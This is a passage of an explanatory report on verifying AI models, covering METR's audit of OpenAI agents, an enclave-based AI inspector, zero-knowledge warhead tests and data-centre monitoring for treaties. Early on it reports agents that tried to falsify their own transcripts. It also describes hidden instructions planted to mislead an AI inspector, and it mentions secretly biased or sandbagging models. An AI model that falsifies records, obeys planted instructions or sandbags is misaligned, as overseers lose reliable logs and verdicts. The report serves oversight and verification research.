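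The first visit lasted only two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, first to clarify how it had built the datasets and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, but until the third visit the investigators thought it was a stage of the agents' project. An agent with a similar name had coordinated much of the work. A report published after the first visit could have been wrong about how the agents organised themselves.

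The material was also far more than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Some of the relevant messages were missing from their data.

OpenAI let the public see much more evidence than Anthropic did in the study of research speed. The private report contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR states that any other redactions important to the conclusions are noted in the text.

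The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. So the team could describe what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but could not identify which training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation would have to trace the cause and judge whether the fixes address it, which could take weeks or months. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

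The investigators also found that the agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents had some success, all of it small. An inspector who reads logs that an AI system can alter therefore can't assume they are accurate, even if the company is honest.

### Independence and staffing

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules for accountants would treat living with or dating the people under audit as a conflict of interest. Refusing payment removes a financial conflict but not these personal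 ones.

An evaluator that needs to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism. In the Hugging Face report, METR says it was aware that its work might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is useful, but readers cannot measure how large the effect was.

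Staffing is a practical limit. METR has six people at Anthropic and has planned two assessments at OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise that also included Google and Meta. If all four companies wanted permanent teams, METR would need many more experienced people, and many of the obvious candidates work for the companies it would be checking.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, by contrast, looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. That work may well make models safer, but it doesn't replace an assessment written for the public.

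A person who inspects the model in the example would also remember parts of the manual and of the developer's design, even if the developer required a confidentiality agreement and the auditor required a security clearance.

### An AI model as the inspector

An AI model can inspect secrets without retaining them if the machine that runs it keeps no record. In 2025, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed "trusted capable model environments", in which two parties give their secrets to a model that both trust. The environment limits what can go in and out, controls how information moves between the parts of the system, and keeps nothing from one use to the next. The model replaces a trusted person in tasks too vague or too large for cryptographic methods, such as judging whether one text paraphrases another.

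Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype for a related problem, in which one side holds secret files and the other wants to ask about them. With the developer as the owner of the files, it would work like this:

1. The developer signs a list of hashes, one for each file.
2. An AI inspector starts inside an enclave. Both sides can read its code and check the attestation.
3. The auditor's software sends a question that the inspector can answer with true, false, unsure or error.
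4. The inspector lists, searches and reads the developer's files through a small set of commands, and compares each file it reads with the signed list.
5. A filter blocks everything except the four permitted answers. The auditor receives the answer and a signed certificate, but no explanation.
6. At the end, the developer receives an encrypted log of the inspector's reasoning, and the enclave keeps nothing.

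Both sides also maintain a chain of hashes. If $q_i$ is the inspector's request number $i$ and $a_i$ is the reply from the developer's machine, then

$$H_i = \text{hash}(H_{i-1}, q_i, a_i)$$

Changing any earlier request or reply would change every later hash, so neither side can rewrite the record afterwards.

Each answer is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits, and a session limited to 40 questions can release at most 80 bits through its answers. That is enough to reveal a few short secrets, but not a model's weights. To stop response times from revealing more, Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes, but the prototype doesn't do this.

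### How well the prototype worked

Rowstron first used the system on its own code and a draft of the paper. The inspector reported that the code lacked the limit on questions that the draft described. This was correct, because he hadn't written that code yet.

Rowstron then tested the system on 21 published computer science papers, treating their public code as secret. For each paper, the auditor's software answered five questions, such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether it was complete. Each inspection took about 20 to 85 minutes. Five answers to the two questions comparing the code with the paper were not the expected "yes", but Rowstron looked at the code and judged them correct. When he gave the software a randomly chosen paper that didn't match the code, it answered "no" to both questions every time.

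A random wrong paper is an easy test, since it usually describes a different system. The other three questions are more informative about errors because they concerned only the code, so the wrong paper should not have affected the answers. But 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron reports under 20%, which is correct only if the total includes the answers to all five questions. He found that most of the changes involved borderline cases, but he did not check every answer by hand.

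An auditor could reduce this kind of error by asking precise questions and having the enclave repeat each one several times. If the enclave released only the majority answer to each question, repetition would not increase the 80-bit limit. But repetition wouldn't correct a mistake the model made every time.

The prototype also needs changes before it could protect the manual. The inspector sends its searches to the developer's machine, so a search for the pump's operating pressure would reveal the figure to the developer. The developer's log also contains the auditor's questions. To keep the searches and questions secret, the developer would have to copy its files into the enclave, and the two sides could encrypt the log so that neither could open it alone.

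The number of documents is another difficulty. With at most 40 questions and 50 file requests per question, the inspector could open no more than 2,000 of the developer's two billion documents, or one in a million. It would need a reliable search to find likely matches before it could judge whether they were paraphrases or translations of the manual.

### Misleading the inspector

A developer could hide instructions in its files that tell the inspector to ignore problems. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text away from a model that has to read the files, so his system preserves evidence of it instead. The developer would have to write any such instructions before the inspection starts, and if the inspector reads them, the chain of hashes records which file they came from. The developer must sign the final record to get a certificate.

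This may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it doesn't make a false verdict look suspicious at the time. In the prototype, only the developer can decrypt the full log, so the auditor may never see the evidence unless a court orders the developer to produce it. The auditor can use some of its questions to ask whether any file contains instructions to an AI reader, but a model that has already followed hidden instructions might also answer incorrectly.

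Even without hidden text, the developer can mislead the inspector by leaving files out. The signed list doesn't show that the files are the ones the developer used for training. A human inspector could ask employees what was missing, but the AI inspector has only the folder it receives.

### Agreeing on an inspecting model

Both sides also have to trust that the model is capable and impartial. Rowstron describes a small open model that would run entirely inside the enclave, but he tested with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a stronger model on Google's servers, so Google received whatever text the inspector sent it. A Google competitor under inspection would hardly accept that. In the prototype, the developer also supplies the account for the outside model, so the auditor would want to fix the choice of model in advance. Rowstron also ran the tests without a real enclave, because his computer's processor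 didn't support one.

This trade-off is less severe than it was, since Pour Demain has already run a model of about 744 billion parameters inside an enclave. The two sides could choose a large open model, commit to its weights and test it on a public manual with known answers. But a model can pass those tests and still be secretly biased toward one side, and the contest over sandbagging models showed how hard that is to detect. To guard against such bias, the developer and the auditor could each choose a model and release a verdict only if the two models agreed. Even then, both models could make the same mistake or be fooled by the same hidden instruction.

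## Could rival states verify each other's models?

A developer and an auditor in the same country can agree on an inspector, buy chips from the same company and take a dispute to court. Two rival governments may reject all three. Suppose the developer in the example works for one state, the manual belongs to the other, and each state suspects the other of cheating and spying. Nuclear powers have a similar problem when they want to prove that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design.

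### A warhead test that reveals nothing

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can count by their silos, submarines and bombers. If a treaty covered stored warheads, inspectors would have to check that a sealed container held a real one. Radiation measurements could show this but would also reveal the warhead's design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a machine that analyses the measurements and displays only a green or red light. Both sides would then have to trust a machine that either might have tampered with.

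In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret measurement. They had explained the principle with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob counts nine pairs to check that she did this. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles the buckets already held.

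For warheads, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves bubbles in an array of detectors, which contain no electronics to tamper with. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), sets out the procedure. The host, which owns the warhead, agrees with the inspector on a total, $N_{max}$, the number of bubbles a detector would show with nothing in the beam. The host knows how many bubbles a genuine warhead will add at each position, $N_{exp}$, and secretly preloads each detector with the rest:

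$$N_{pre} + N_{exp} = N_{max}$$

Suppose the agreed total is 10,000 and a genuine warhead adds 3,000 bubbles at one position. The host preloads that detector with 7,000, so after the measurement it shows about 10,000, like every other detector in the array. The inspector knew that number in advance and so learns nothing about the design. Chance makes the total vary by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), but the inspector learns nothing from this variation either, because the host gives the preload the same kind of random noise as the measurement.

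A dishonest host could bring a fake that adds 3,500 bubbles and preload its detector with 6,500. To prevent this, the inspector also has a reference warhead, perhaps picked at random from a deployment site. The host supplies a pair of preloaded detectors for each position, and the inspector chooses which one to use on each object.

| | Reference warhead (adds 3,000) | Fake (adds 3,500) |
|---|---|---|
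| Detector preloaded with 7,000 | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Detector preloaded with 6,500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

If the inspector pairs them as the host hoped, both totals are 10,000 and the fake passes. Otherwise the totals are 9,500 and 10,500, each wrong by five times the normal variation. If the host preloads both detectors with 7,000, the fake always shows 10,500. The host's best chance of escaping detection is therefore 50% per round, or about 3% over five rounds. This is consistent with Glaser (2015), which gives 95% confidence after five rounds. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a wrong total reveals something about the objects.

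*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a small version with seven detectors and an agreed total of 1,191, tested on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. An arrangement identical to the reference gave the expected flat result, and the detectors clearly exposed three of four altered ones. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was marginal, since chance alone would produce a difference that large 1.3% of the time.

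Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds that the host escapes detection in an inspection of ten objects when only the reference is genuine. The host's preloads all match by luck one time in ten. If the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the test lowers this probability.

Experts who reviewed the proposal at Sandia National Laboratories considered the inspector's late choice one of its most important features. But Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015) that the test shows only that the objects match one another. Unless the inspector has some other reason to believe that the reference is a warhead, all the objects could be equivalent to an empty container.

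### Where the comparison with models fails

A state could show inspectors a model that doesn't know the manual and keep a second one that does. The warhead test can't find hidden warheads either, but a hidden warhead needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, while a copy of the 140-gigabyte model in the example fits on an ordinary disk. Dismantling a warhead leaves a state with one fewer, but deleting a model achieves little if someone has kept a copy.

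A deeper problem is that inspectors have no reference object. Two models that were never trained on the manual can differ in all 70 billion weights, so neither can serve as a template for a model that lacks this knowledge. A matching test could show that a model is identical to one inspectors have already examined, but an ordinary hash does that with less effort.

Arms-control experts also use attribute tests, which check for an agreed property such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The 200 questions with a pass mark are a test of this kind. Glaser and colleagues note that once the two sides have fixed the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating the test will miss. This is another reason for an auditor to keep the questions secret.

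The inspector's ability to choose late what to check does carry over to AI. One state can commit to a record of what its computers did, and the other can then choose at random which parts to check.

### Record everything, then check a sample

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applies this idea to whole data centres. His working draft assumes that the two states trust none of each other's chips. The system would work as follows:

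1. Inspectors and guards make sure that data can enter or leave a group of AI servers only through monitored cables. Sensors watch for radio and sound signals that could bypass them.
2. On each cable, a splitter sends a copy of the traffic to a network tap, a simple device that hashes the data without interpreting them.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. The host receives the same signal and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. A relay owned by the host also retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself.
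4. The host keeps the original traffic and a list of what each part of it was, such as a reply to a user or a file download.
5. At any later time, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The host has to produce the matching traffic, and fails the challenge if it can't.
6. The traffic goes into a sealed evaluation facility inside the host's data centre. The facility contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. Each cluster reruns the computation and checks it against the treaty's rules.
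7. If the clusters agree, the facility releases a short verdict to both states. If they disagree, it releases nothing, and the states investigate.

The only parts that both states have to inspect and accept are simple optical and physical ones, such as a type of splitter made of fused strands of glass. A state may still need fast AI chips from a supplier it doesn't trust, even in its own cluster. Cankaya proposes a small trusted device that gives the chip the inputs but withholds the result the host claimed, so that a compromised chip can't simply repeat it.

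By the usual sampling formula, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects one workload in 1,000. Cankaya expects this to deter a state that wants to cheat while appearing to comply, since a single detection would expose it. Honest errors can also cause mismatches, as in any rerun. If the inspecting state treats every mismatch as cheating, the treaty will soon collapse, but if it excuses them all, the host can pass off cheating as a fault. The states therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

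The design protects the host's secrets better than the inspecting state's. All three clusters receive the same inputs, and the host can watch the line that carries challenges into the facility. If the inspecting state sent the 200 questions about the manual, the host could probably read them. Encrypting the questions and keeping them from the host's cluster would solve this, but the host could then no longer check what the other clusters were doing.

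Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya describes progress on several parts:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial versions; Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to capture traffic at its Frankfurt exchange | A version tested against attacks by a state |
| Removing hidden messages from network traffic | A reprogrammed network switch from Rice University | A simpler device with the function fixed in its circuits |
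| Exact reruns on different hardware | Cankaya's emulator, which he has demonstrated on a 4-billion-parameter model | Speed |
| An AI inspector | A demonstration by Hausenloy and Li that told training from ordinary use, based on power, memory and temperature readings | Resistance to deliberate deception |
| Memory checks | First experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design | A protocol that works for many kinds of data |

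Memory checks could help find a hidden model. The inspecting state fills a machine's entire memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them all quickly enough, it has no room left for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. The check can't find a copy on a disk outside the data centre.

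### What different devices reveal

Taps are one of several ways to monitor a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares them with security features inside AI chips and with analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use. Another option is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In the version engineers could probably build soonest, a secure processor sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors or restricts what the chip does.

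| Device | What it can reveal | What the states must trust | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The code, data and model that the chip used | Both: the chip's designer and manufacturer | States may have to replace flawed chips |
| FlexHEG beside the chip | The chip's operations, memory and communications, depending on the design | Both: the added processor and its case | Factories would have to mass-produce new hardware |
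| Network tap | Data that pass between machines | Host: that the tap doesn't spy. Inspecting state: that no data bypass it | The most revealing positions require redesigned equipment |
| Power meter or other analog sensor | How hard the chips are working | Host: that the sensor has no hidden functions. Inspecting state: that the readings are genuine | The readings are imprecise and contain little about the task |

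Baker and colleagues think chip features have more potential for precise verification than any other device, but doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. States could instead add taps and sensors to the chips they already have, but a precise system might need millions of these devices, one for each chip.

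A FlexHEG can also enforce a treaty by blocking forbidden programs. This is useful against a state that cheats, but dangerous if one state can use it to shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Power meters expose the least, which makes them easier for a host to accept but also easier to fool. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably classify a rival state's computing work. An operator could disguise training as ordinary use by making it about 20% slower, a delay that a government could easily tolerate. An inspector could use power readings more reliably by first reading the host's code, recording the power pattern while an approved model runs, and later watching only for departures from that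 pattern. The host would have to grant access to its code again after each major change.

### What states could verify now, and what would take years

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, assessed six kinds of agreement. It made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could split training among many small data centres and that a treaty might cover secret military uses.

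| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
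| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States could already verify some agreements, which resemble older ones on nuclear energy or shared institutions. A rule about computations in data centres, which the manual would require, is harder to verify because one state can't see what another's computers are doing. Harack and colleagues think a few years of work could solve this. One of their schemes combines simple monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

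Scher and Thiergart estimated times for individual methods:

| Method | Estimated time | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Inspections, cameras and special networking equipment |
| Recognising approved work by its power pattern | Under 2 years | Temporary access to code |
| Proving that the evaluated model is the one in use | 1 to 4 years | Enclaves that can withstand attacks by a state |
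| Rerunning parts of the declared work | 1 to 5 years | A data centre that both sides trust |
| FlexHEG | 2 to 5 years | New hardware in large quantities |

The first method relies on the fact that training a large model requires much more communication between chips than using one to write text. Large training runs link thousands of chips that exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that writes text can run on a much smaller group and send out only its words. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with each other and restrict their links to everything else. They would not need access to code. But the restriction might also block harmless work with images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could make it ineffective.

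Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term than Harack and colleagues. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, although most of the technical methods would take years to develop. The two groups differ largely on how much access a state would grant. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and point out that inspectors who visit data centres and read code can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would still work if states insisted on protecting their secrets.

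### Amounts of computing and contents of models

The methods closest to practical use can check how much computing a state does, but most can't check what a model has learned. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, so inspectors can count and track them. The inspecting state can then multiply the number of chips by the hours available, subtract the work it has verified, and check whether the remainder is enough for a forbidden training run.

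Even this calculation has gaps. To save memory, developers often repeat some operations during training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that officially takes $10^{25}$ operations while the chips perform $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. A host that claimed this extra work without doing it could use the spare $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the example from scratch more than four times.

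Teaching a finished model the manual takes far less. By a common rule of thumb, training requires about six operations per parameter for each token. For 100 passes through the manual's 150,000 tokens, this comes to

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^5) \times 100 = 6.3 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. A modern AI chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second would need about 4.4 hours, although in practice several chips would share the work. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 72,000 would be over 16,000 times as many as the host needed.

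Better meters wouldn't solve this, because a chip does essentially the same arithmetic when it trains on the manual as when it trains on a cookery book. To tell the two apart, an inspector has to examine the data, code or weights, which a state may guard as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. The inspector also needs a good test. Scher and Thiergart describe securing an evaluation as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, and making it effective as a long-term scientific problem.

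A claim that a state has no model that knows the manual is even harder to verify, because it covers models that inspectors have never seen. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into accounting for the chips in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. To find hidden data centres, inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. But Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A state could run one undeclared copy of the model in the example on a few chips, far below that threshold.

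People may be better able than devices to notice such a small project. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work as further layers of verification. States could start using these layers with little preparation, and they can cover any kind of violation, including a secret model. Their reliability depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are, and a project to train one model on one manual might need only a handful of people.

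### Should rivals develop these methods together?

Harack and colleagues argue that states should invest in verification methods before they have a treaty to verify, because better methods give negotiators more options. New ways to verify missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. Each state also has more reason to trust a device if its own engineers have helped design it and have tried to break it. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides examine simple, open designs and take apart random samples to check for additions.

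The main security objection is that monitoring equipment could be used for spying. A tap sits on the cables that carry a state's most valuable data, and an altered chip can be almost impossible to recognise. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. By his account, three decades of work on electronics that both sides can trust in nuclear inspections have produced only extremely simple chips. His design does not need such electronics, but he accepts that a leak of even a few bits from the evaluation facility could matter.

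Either side could also build a replica of the system and practise attacking it in private. Scher and Thiergart add that superintelligent AI could probably defeat current methods if it tried.

These are strong reasons not to install untested equipment in a sensitive data centre, but weaker reasons to avoid joint research, because researchers can test most of the equipment without real secrets. Philippe and colleagues tested the warhead method on metal cubes, and engineers from two rival states could test taps and evaluation facilities on a public model such as Apertus. Each side would still learn something about how the other attacks and defends hardware, so both would probably withhold their best techniques.

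After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Wu reports no agreement on inspections or on limits for AI models. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but neither term gives an inspector anything to measure.

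An incident channel doesn't require either state to open a data centre to inspectors. It most resembles the first agreement that Harack and colleagues assessed, which is to share knowledge of risks. States can already do this if they accept that the other side might misuse what it learns. If one state reported that a model had leaked a restricted manual, the other could ask questions through the channel but would have no right to examine the model.
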